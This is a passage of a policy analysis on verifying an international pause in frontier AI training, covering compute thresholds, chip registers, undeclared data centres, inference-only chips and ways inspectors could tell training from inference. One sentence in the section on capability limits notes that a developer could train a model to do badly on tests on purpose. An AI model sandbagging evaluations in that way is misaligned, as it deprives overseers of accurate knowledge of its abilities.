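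Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think the harm from setting the limit too high would be enormous. They therefore set the ceiling below the level they expect to be dangerous with mid-2025 methods, to leave some room for better methods. Models trained with around 10^22 operations have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that number by accident. The monitored tier is also meant to let inspectors see how capable models of a given size are becoming.

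Many existing models exceed the proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably now passed 10^26, a hundred times the ceiling. People could keep using all these models, but companies could not train successors at a similar scale.

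The limits would also affect organisations far from the frontier. The larger model in *Thomson* used more than four times as many operations as the MIRI draft allows for an existing model, but less than a twentieth of the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act imposes its stricter duties. The work took about 88,000 chip-hours, or roughly five weeks on a hundred of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which a national laboratory or a medium-sized company could afford.

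### Other places to draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in several proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^25 operations. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would require a licence from 10^25 and prohibit training only above 10^27. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates for the largest models, a developer now at 10^26 would take almost a year and a half to reach 10^27. A ceiling that high would slow development later without pausing it now. Its advantage is that it would affect only a handful of companies.

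Miotti would also cap how fast a data centre can calculate at 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre at 10^20, which is roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. An inspector can check such a cap by counting chips and measuring electricity, without reading any code, so it exposes fewer secrets than a limit on training runs. But the inspector wouldn't learn what the chips are doing. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would do more than 10^26 operations in a year, so a speed cap only controls training if something else limits how long a run can last. The cap would also stop a company from building a larger centre just to serve customers.

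Limiting what a model can do would fit the purpose of a pause more closely than limiting compute. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this, but nobody can predict a model's abilities in advance, so an inspector would have to test the finished model, and its developer could have copied it by then. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests on purpose. Capability tests are therefore more useful for deciding when to change a compute limit than for enforcing a limit on abilities.

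The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that doesn't depend on the size of a training run. A government could require AI companies to use their computing capacity only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Companies would keep their revenue but have no capacity for training. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the work was for customers. They would need to watch for evasions, such as a friendly outside firm using the service to generate training data and selling it back. The rule would therefore also bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. Companies could still stockpile training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could find more efficient ways to run models.

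The AI Futures Project wrote this as a stopgap for American companies, to be followed by a looser rule that reserves perhaps 70% of capacity for customers and 25% for published safety research. In what it considers the ideal system, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. This would reward safer methods as well as slower progress. But the estimates are subjective, and a hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule applies equally to every frontier company and is harder to abuse.

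Better algorithms weaken a numerical limit on training operations, because companies can train more capable models without exceeding it. A total ban avoids this problem because it prohibits training however few operations are needed. But the ban would have to cover everyone who owns enough chips to train such models, and the number of those owners grows as algorithms improve.

### Sixteen chips for a year

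The largest group of chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, could pass 10^22 operations, where the draft starts to require approval, in about 18 days. This assumes that each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, so the group does 6.4 × 10^15 a second. In a year it could do about 2 × 10^23 operations. It would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24, and few people would wait that long for a model that would be out of date before it was finished.

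Now suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that each year a developer needs a third as many operations for the same result. The year-long run falls short of 10^24 operations by a factor of about five, and efficiency would improve fivefold in log 5 / log 3 years, or nearly a year and a half. A developer who started a year-long run about 18 months from now could therefore match what 10^24 operations achieve with today's methods, and would have the finished model a year later. The treaty body would have had no right to approve or monitor the chips, although the run itself would have been illegal without approval once it passed 10^22 operations.

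The answer depends heavily on the rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. In one that it uses, the compute needed for pre-training halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate the 16 chips catch up after 19 months, with an interval of 10 to 33 months. The table covers a wider range of rates.

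| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Months until a year-long run on 16 H100s could match today's 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 46 |
| 2 times | 28 |
| 3 times | 17 |
| 6 times | 11 |
| 60 times | 5 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. The slowest rate in the table comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern language model, removed improvements such as better optimisers one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. After including other improvements from published research, they put the total gain for small models between 2012 and 2023 at less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5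 times a year. A widely used earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. The biggest advance of the period, the switch to the transformer design that nearly all language models now use, saves proportionally more compute in larger runs, so small developers gained much less from it than large ones. This helps a treaty, but only to a limited extent, because the models in their experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Sixteen H100s running for a year could train a far larger model, so the rate for those chips is probably faster than 1.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from the test scores of released models, but did not have enough data to determine how the rate depends on scale.

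The example also assumes 16-bit arithmetic and modest utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A year-long run gets halfway to 10^24, and if efficiency tripled each year, it would make up the difference in less than eight months. Chip design matters less, because the draft measures its limit in H100-equivalents, so an owner of faster chips is allowed fewer of them.

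Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A single invention with that effect would more than close the fivefold gap at once, and the treaty body might learn of it only after developers had started to use it.

### Would a pause slow the erosion?

All these rates come from years when companies' spending on computing was rising. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models better algorithms as the result of experiments, which need chips. If that is right, a treaty that restricts research compute also slows the algorithmic improvements that undermine its limit. Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this, because the gains they found in large runs depended on developers having more compute.

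Tadepalli's model suggests otherwise. With chips and human researchers both held fixed, AI systems doing research made progress accelerate on their own in 49% of his simulations. But his model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which the other model treats as the main constraint. Neither model settles whether the erosion would stop without restrictions on research, so a treaty designer could not safely assume that it would.

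### A weaker limit or a wider one

If the parties leave the limit at 10^24 operations while efficiency triples each year, then after three years a legal training run would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. The treaty would then permit models that the parties had meant to prevent.

Lowering the limit can hold the capability of an unmonitored cluster constant, but it brings more people under the rules. At the same rate of progress, the parties would have to cut the allowance from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Halfway through the third year, even a single H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2025, would exceed the limit. The rules would by then cover university departments, small start-ups and some hobbyists, even if they were doing nothing dangerous.

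Governments would also need different ways to find these people. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that detection gets much harder below that size. Even a cluster at the original allowance of 16 is far too small for satellites to detect. Enforcing that limit would depend on sales records, informants and searches by the owner's government, and each time governments lowered it, more people would be subject to these methods. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring could reach ordinary consumer computers, and say that trying would be morally undesirable.

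Treaty designers therefore have to decide how much erosion of the limit to tolerate before extending the restrictions to more models. A low initial ceiling, such as 10^24 FLOP, can delay that step because it would take some years of progress for models under the ceiling to become dangerous. But a low ceiling also rules out a larger number of useful models from the first day. The choice depends partly on breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one.

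### Ways around a training limit

Critics argue that compute was never a good measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Developers could not escape the MIRI draft's limits by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during post-training, because both count toward them. The draft would still allow a good deal of useful retraining of existing models. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For a model that took 10^25 operations to pre-train, 1% is 10^23, the draft's limit on retraining. Lowering that limit would prevent more retraining,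 but it would also restrict companies that adapt published models for ordinary purposes.

A training limit does not cover the extra compute that a finished model can use on a hard problem. Barnett replies that if dangerous results require a lot of this compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. If they require little, the treaty would also have to control how models are run, which would be much harder because a model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few. He proposes stopping before anyone trains a model that can produce dangerous results with so little compute. That would be too late if one already exists, and some governments may disagree about whether it does.

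Developers might also split a training run across several sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that the 16-chip rule alone would not prevent this. The paper recommends adding memory limits to the registration rules, backed by chip tracking and whistleblowing.

These objections are convincing against a fixed limit that nobody revises, but less so against compute limits in general, because the critics have not identified another quantity that inspectors can measure before a model exists. A limit on training compute is defensible as the main rule for a pause of a few years. It would become steadily less reliable over a pause lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, unless restrictions on research worked.

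### Signs of a badly set limit

The monitored tier should give the earliest evidence that a ceiling is too high. Suppose that in the third year of a pause, a model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations scores as well as a 10^24 model did in the first year. Efficiency has then more than tripled, regardless of published estimates, and the parties need to lower the ceiling or accept a weaker treaty.

Declared runs that bunch just below 10^24, or many sites with 15 H100s each, would be another warning sign. Some bunching is innocent, since people who obey a rule often go right up to its limit. Bunching is more worrying if the runs build on one another or the sites share an owner.

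If the limit is too low, inspectors will spend most of their time approving harmless projects, and the technical body will routinely grant exceptions. This wastes effort and gives officials discretion over which universities and companies may work. Frequent emergency changes would also be a bad sign. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the training limits or the 16-chip allowance immediately for 30 days, after which the change lapses unless the United States and China both approve it. This power is sensible after a sudden breakthrough, but if it were used every few months, the owner of a dozen chips could not be sure of staying within the law.

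The most serious warning sign would be a limit set well below the smallest violation inspectors can detect. Honest owners would register their chips and accept inspections, while owners willing to lie would avoid both.

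## Finding the chips and controlling new ones

Nobody has a complete account of where the world's AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The buildings it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with legal powers should do better.

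### Building the register

The MIRI draft first gives each government 120 days from the treaty's start to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and report it to the treaty's technical body. The resulting register lists each group's location, the type and number of its chips, any serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. Governments update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest governments could encourage owners to come forward by buying their chips or subsidising their electricity.

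Some owners will lie or forget, so officials would compare the register with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell. Suppose the records show that buyers in one country received a million chips. The register lists 960,000, certificates of destruction cover 25,000, and 10,000 are in transit. That leaves 5,000 chips to explain. Chips are separate objects, so an inspector with serial numbers could ask a buyer what happened to particular ones, whereas nuclear inspectors have to allow for measurement error. The records are the weaker part, because servers pass through resellers, companies go bankrupt, and a buyer may be a front for someone else.

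Inspectors would also count chips on site, at least in samples. If 1% of the entries in a large register were false, a random check of 300 entries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would be 26%. Sampling the register would expose a carelessly kept one much more reliably than a small, deliberate deception, and it could never find chips that nobody had entered.

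To keep the register accurate, the draft requires governments to give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. The technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction, since someone could repair them. The rules for small quantities are looser. Governments only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is assembling a new cluster from loose chips, because Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to be missing once officials have catalogued the clusters.

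### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to follow than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip. Each of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint by three Berkeley professors. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors.

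Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the memory and processor plants through packaging, testing and assembly until it was installed in a declared data centre. They could distinguish AI chips from the phone chips that some of the same plants make, because AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices and much more high-bandwidth memory. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Barnett and colleagues add that inspectors could check that a plant makes only authorised designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips. They could confirm that a plant had closed by checking satellite images and its electricity use.

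The draft also allows a cap on yearly chip production, so that no party can build up a large stock and then leave the treaty. The Iran deal limited enriched uranium for a similar reason. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites that deal as a precedent for designing an AI pause around breakout time.

Barnett considers tracking new production much easier than tracking chips already sold. A secret factory for frontier chips is not realistic today, and new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. If factory tracking works, hidden sites cannot get new chips, so most of the searching has to happen only once, at the start.

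China's own chip industry weakens this argument. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. Scher and colleagues note that China already produces some notable AI chips. Sales records from Nvidia and TSMC do not cover chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese plant makes, so foreign inspectors would need access to those plants. The more China can make at home, the less pressure other countries can apply by withholding machines and parts.

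China may also dislike the draft's rules on factory equipment. Sales of chips between parties have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines need the consent of both the United States and China, which together form the draft's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by noting that a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country had left the treaty. But the United States could use the same rule to keep ASML's best machines out of China for as long as the pause lasted, and China might see this as an American export control that it had itself agreed to.

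TSMC's importance raises another political problem, because China claims Taiwan as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and open to inspection. Taiwan already follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty in this way without being a recognised party.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. For each size of site, the table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten estimate an observer could see from outside, and the date by which governments are expected to have registered such sites, according to the appendix to the MIRI draft.

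| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large buildings, substations and transmission lines | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Possibly just a 12-metre container | Day 100 |

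The cooling equipment explains why satellites become much less useful below about 10,000 chips. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, yet it has cooling towers of a kind normally used on far larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The limit is based on this small test and on public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

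Electricity supply offers a separate way to find data centres. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed large industrial sites, and satellites could also see the construction work needed to bury a line. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had been turned into a data centre. Utilities could report customers whose demand stays high and flat day and night, but only if their government let them, and a site with its own generators might not appear in their records. A cluster of 100 chips might not stand out either, because it uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

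For smaller sites, investigators would depend mostly on documents and people. They could look for unusual purchases of servers and cooling equipment, or interview the technicians who build data centres. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to infiltrate smuggling networks. The draft also offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. Its appendix rates tips as more useful to foreign inspectors than to domestic authorities, who have other ways of investigating in their own country.

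The appendix's schedule is plausible for a government that wants to find every cluster. A police force with sales records could locate a 1,000-chip site that no satellite would notice. But a rival mainly fears that the government itself is hiding the site, in which case the police would not look for it. Under the schedule, registering the smallest covered clusters is also expected to take until the second year, although the treaty requires all covered clusters to be registered within 120 days. Honest governments could therefore be in breach almost at once.

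A government that wanted to cheat could keep chips off the register before the treaty began, divert new ones before they reached a declared site, or put them where foreigners have least access. Barnett is particularly concerned about military data centres, because even an honest government would struggle to prove that its bases held no undeclared chips. States that expected a treaty might also stockpile chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that active concealment could hide a site of 10,000 H100s or, with difficulty, one of 100,000.

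Challenge inspections are meant to settle such suspicions. Under the draft, the host has 24 hours to open a suspected site, and officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A country may have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. If one of 1,000 similar buildings in a country held hidden chips, 20 random visits would have only a 2% chance of finding them, so inspectors would need intelligence about where to go.

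A more serious defect is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. An accused state has no such veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their own intelligence as well, but intelligence that identified a particular building would not give inspectors access to it.

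### How many missing chips would matter

Smuggling under existing US export controls shows that governments track chips far less well than a treaty would require. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The tenfold range is a sign of how poorly governments can follow chips after their first sale. Fithian argues that chips leave long paper trails because businesses record such expensive equipment to reduce their taxes. That should be true of most commercial buyers, but paper trails help much less with smuggled chips, which, as Barnett notes, may not appear in any formal records.

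The number of missing chips a treaty could tolerate depends on how much computing they could do. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in 29 days. Forty thousand would perform 5 × 10^26 operations in a year. The largest known training runs had probably passed about 10^26, a fifth of that amount, by the start of 2026. Fithian says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips were no faster than H100s and ran at the same utilisation, that run would also have used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. If they were faster, it would have used more.

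If each of the world's 20.2 million chips counted as one H100, 1,000 chips would be 0.005% of the stock and 40,000 would be 0.2%. A census that found 99.8% of all chips could therefore still miss enough for a very large training run. The low estimate for chips smuggled into China is 100,000, two and a half times as many, and the million chips that might remain unaccounted for would make up 25 clusters of 40,000. Most of that million are probably scattered among ordinary businesses and would never end up in one place.

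The two violations differ greatly in how easily their power use would reveal them. The 40,000 chips alone would draw 28 megawatts at 700 watts each. The whole site would draw 40 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one kilowatt per chip, or 56 megawatts if the servers, network and cooling used as much power as the chips. All three figures are well above the level at which satellite images usually reveal a data centre, and the owner would have to keep the site hidden for a year. Dividing the chips among many small buildings would make each one less conspicuous, but it would also slow the training and involve more people who might talk.

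A site with 1,000 chips would draw only about one megawatt, and foreign inspectors would probably miss it, so the parties could not reliably enforce the 10^24 ceiling against a government determined to break it on a small scale. This matters less at present because dozens of existing models are larger than any that such a site could train in a month. The parties would do better to decide how many missing chips to tolerate based on the smallest cluster that could train a dangerous model, and to leave a wide margin because nobody knows how large that cluster is.

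The tolerance for hidden chips would also shrink as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled each year, about 4,400 hidden H100s could do in two years what 40,000 can do now. Even if a tenth of the hidden chips failed every year, the remaining ones together could do far more each year.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Nautilus interviewed two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Under the plan, factories would stop making the general-purpose AI chips that fill today's data centres, which can train models, and make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones. People could go on using existing models, but developers would gradually lose the hardware they need to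 train new ones. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause and will keep to it only if each can verify that the other does too.

Inference-only chips are possible because training requires operations that inference does not. When a model answers a question, data passes through its weights without changing them. To train the model, chips must also work backwards through it to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, store intermediate results, and then adjust the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips also have to exchange these adjustments over very fast connections. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Designers could also make it run only models that had passed safety tests.

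The most restrictive design builds one model permanently into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1, from the Toronto start-up Taalas. Its circuits contain the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, so nobody can use the chip to train another model. Taalas claims the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had independently tested this when the article appeared. The HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory, which would help factory inspectors tell it from a training chip.

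A chip like this is hard to sell while new models come out every few months, because it quickly becomes outdated. The Mint article, whose authors also worked on the paper, argues that a pause would remove this problem. Size is another difficulty, because the largest open models take up about a terabyte and each would have to be spread over many such chips. Engineers also could not easily correct a dangerous flaw found after production. The HC1 has some memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, but fixing a serious flaw might mean replacing the chips.

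More flexible inference chips would avoid some of these drawbacks but would be easier to convert to training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that suitable chips are one to four years away, and warns that owners could probably use some of today's inference chips for training fairly easily. Others may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in a fixed order. A treaty would therefore need an agreed test of how badly a chip performs at training, and experts would have to try to defeat each new design before factories mass-produced it.

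### Could it last a decade?

The Mint article claims that a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. It argues that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheating government or company would have to disguise the work as ordinary service to customers throughout. It also predicts that governments would weigh a quick gain from cheating against the loss of a valuable long-term agreement.

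Gan argues that a pause weakens as countries install more chips, which gives some support for stopping chip production. In his main illustrative example, computing capacity doubles every six months and the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months. If the stock of training-capable chips stopped growing, the pause would no longer weaken for this reason.

Efficiency gains are harder to stop. In a year, 40,000 hidden H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how many H100s could achieve the same result later, as efficiency improves.

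| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | H100s needed after 5 years | H100s needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5,300 | 700 |
| 2 times | 1,250 | 40 |
| 3 times | 165 | Fewer than 1 |

At the slowest rate, inspectors would still be looking for a sizeable cluster after ten years. If efficiency tripled every year, a single H100 could by then match the original run, and about 70 could match a run a hundred times larger. Gaming cards, which a ban on data-centre chips might not cover, would then matter too. Progress may well slow when developers have less hardware for experiments, so the bottom row could be too pessimistic. Even so, the ten-year claim depends on slow algorithmic progress or effective limits on research, and changing the chips guarantees neither.

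### Weak points of the hardwired plan

The transition would be the most dangerous period. If factories kept making training-capable chips while engineers developed replacements, and capacity doubled every six months as Gan assumes, a two-year delay would leave 16 times as much training capacity to control. Stopping production first would avoid this, but AI companies would get almost no new capacity until the inference-only chips arrived. In either case, the old chips would keep running for years, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was training on them. The Mint paper concedes that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of existing chips. The hardwired plan therefore needs most of the accounting that the MIRI draft needs.

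Phasing out the declared chips would also make hidden ones more valuable. Forty thousand undeclared H100s are a tiny share of today's stock, but they could give whoever hid them a large advantage once everyone else had given up the chips needed for training. The threat that a rival would resume training deters cheating only if the rival still has suitable chips. The parties could reduce their stocks in matched steps and keep a small reserve under joint guard, although a government might seize the reserve on its territory in a crisis.

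Inference-only chips would still allow some kinds of progress. Developers improve some models by having them attempt many problems and training on the best attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so a cheat could do it on legal chips and would need fewer hidden chips for the training. People might also get more out of approved models by running them for longer or combining them in new ways.

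One proposal is to create "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These could allow research that needs new models, such as work on proteins or climate, to continue. Their size would be critical, because even 1% of today's stock would be about 200,000 chips, more than enough for a run like the one that produced GPT-6 Astra. The preserves would need closer supervision than any ordinary data centre, and governments would argue over whose projects to admit.

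The cost would also be considerable. At about $30,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, today's 20.2 million chips would cost about $600 billion. This is a rough estimate, since the stock includes different chips and many have lost value. Owners replace AI chips every few years anyway, so a gradual phase-out would destroy much less value than an immediate one. The Mint paper also warns that companies with approved models could become monopolies unless governments regulated them, because new competitors could not train better models and the dominant models might be built into the hardware.

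The MIRI draft would instead let factories keep making general-purpose chips under supervision, because of their economic value. It mentions a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if tracking and anti-smuggling measures prove unworkable. If inspectors could track chips reliably, this approach would be cheaper and easier to reverse than the hardwired plan. The hardwired plan becomes more attractive the longer the pause has to last, since its limits depend less on watching every chip every day.

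### Location checks, remote limits and keys

Controls built into chips could make both plans easier to supervise. The simplest is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns a reply that only it can produce. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers can narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes location checks as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips.

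A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A chip that stops replying may be broken, unplugged or in a secret data centre, so inspectors would need to follow up. Remote limits are more powerful because they restrict what the owner can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting how fast chips can communicate, which would stop owners from linking them into a large training cluster. Chips could also require a licence that expires, so a stolen chip would stop working unless somebody renewed its licence.

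A treaty could not yet rely on these controls. Current chips would need new firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware, before they could report their location. Owners could decline to install it, and states could probably defeat it. Governments could bundle it with important security updates, but that would help mainly with private owners. Scher and colleagues think the most realistic estimate is that controls that competent states would struggle to break need two to five more years of development. Retrofitting tracked chips might take another one to two years. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on guarded buildings and physical counts.

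Remote limits also depend on cryptographic keys, and whoever holds the keys has power over the chips. If the manufacturer held them, China would have to trust Nvidia, an American company subject to American law. If each government held the keys to its own chips, the controls could help it police its companies but would not reassure its rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a system of shared control in which the chips for a large training run would start only after every party had cryptographically approved the work.

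Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions that their draft does not require. Chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep running, or the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would make it much harder for a country to leave the treaty and start training immediately. It would also give each government a way to disable hospitals, banks and companies in the other country during an unrelated dispute, and anyone who stole the keys might be able to do the same.

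Joint approval for new training runs carries less risk, because a refusal delays one project and leaves existing services running. A shutdown power held jointly by the two governments would be safer still, but neither could use it against the other without the other's consent. Armies would be especially unlikely to accept a switch on their chips that a rival could use. Military sites are also among the hardest to inspect, so the controls would probably be weakest at the sites that rivals suspect most.

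## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is and how many chips it holds, they have to find out whether the chips are serving an approved model or training a new one. They cannot tell by walking around, because both jobs are simple arithmetic done on the same chips. The MIRI draft also permits some training, so at many sites inspectors would have to confirm that a training run is the one the host government declared.

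*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that declared sites did no other large jobs, and that no large sites are missing from the declarations. The search for hidden chips covers the last task, and the other three take place at known sites. A rational violator would cheat in whichever way inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors catch 95% of false records but only 40% of unrecorded jobs, they have a 40% chance of catching such a violator.

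### How training differs from inference

Training a model and using it to answer questions differ most in their network traffic, because the chips in a large training run keep exchanging their adjustments to the model's weights. If a model has 100 billion weights and each adjustment takes two bytes, every group of chips holding a copy of the model has 200 gigabytes to share after each step, unless the developer compresses the data. A group answering questions exchanges only text with the outside world, and a thousand-word answer fits in a few kilobytes. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that efficient inference needs fast links among only dozens to low hundreds of chips.

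Training a model also uses memory differently from running one. To run a model, chips hold its weights and a temporary record of each conversation. To train one, they also hold intermediate results, the adjustments to the weights, and usually running averages that determine how far each weight moves. Training a model therefore takes several times as much memory as running it. Training also changes the weights, whereas an approved model's weights should stay the same.

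Chips in a training run usually work in step, so their power draw rises and falls regularly as they calculate, exchange adjustments and update the model. During inference, power draw depends on what customers ask for. Chips draw more power when they process a prompt than when they generate an answer, because generating an answer leaves them waiting for data from memory.

Training and inference also differ in their outputs. Inference produces answers that an inspector can reproduce from the model and the prompt, while training produces new weights, which the operator never has to show anyone.

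A determined government could narrow most of these differences between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart think a violator could imitate many outward signs of inference by making training perhaps 20% less efficient, which a state could tolerate. Reinforcement learning also makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model's attempts at problems are ordinary inference.

### Six layers of evidence

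Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Their working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it has not gone through formal peer review. It deals only with computing that uses thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation would do about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the MIRI draft's ceiling, so the layers could work as intended and still miss a smaller prohibited run.

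The chip would provide the first layer of checks. It would start only with approved basic software, which would keep signed records of the code, data and model behind each result. This would give inspectors the fullest view of the work, but they would have to trust hardware that the operator controls and that a company in a rival country may have designed. Such hardware has a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers cannot repair most flaws in finished chips, so a serious flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

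Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should have sent. Engineers can add some taps to existing machines, and both sides can examine the devices beforehand. But a tap on a fast link could fill a one-terabyte drive in seconds, so it would have to discard nearly all the data. Tapping the links between individual chips would mean redesigning proprietary parts. If the operator encrypts the traffic, analysing it requires the keys. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

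Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power and temperature. Inspectors could use them to estimate how much work the chips did, then check whether the declared jobs would have required that much. Putting a sensor on every chip would take millions of sensors. Using one for each rack would be cheaper but less precise.

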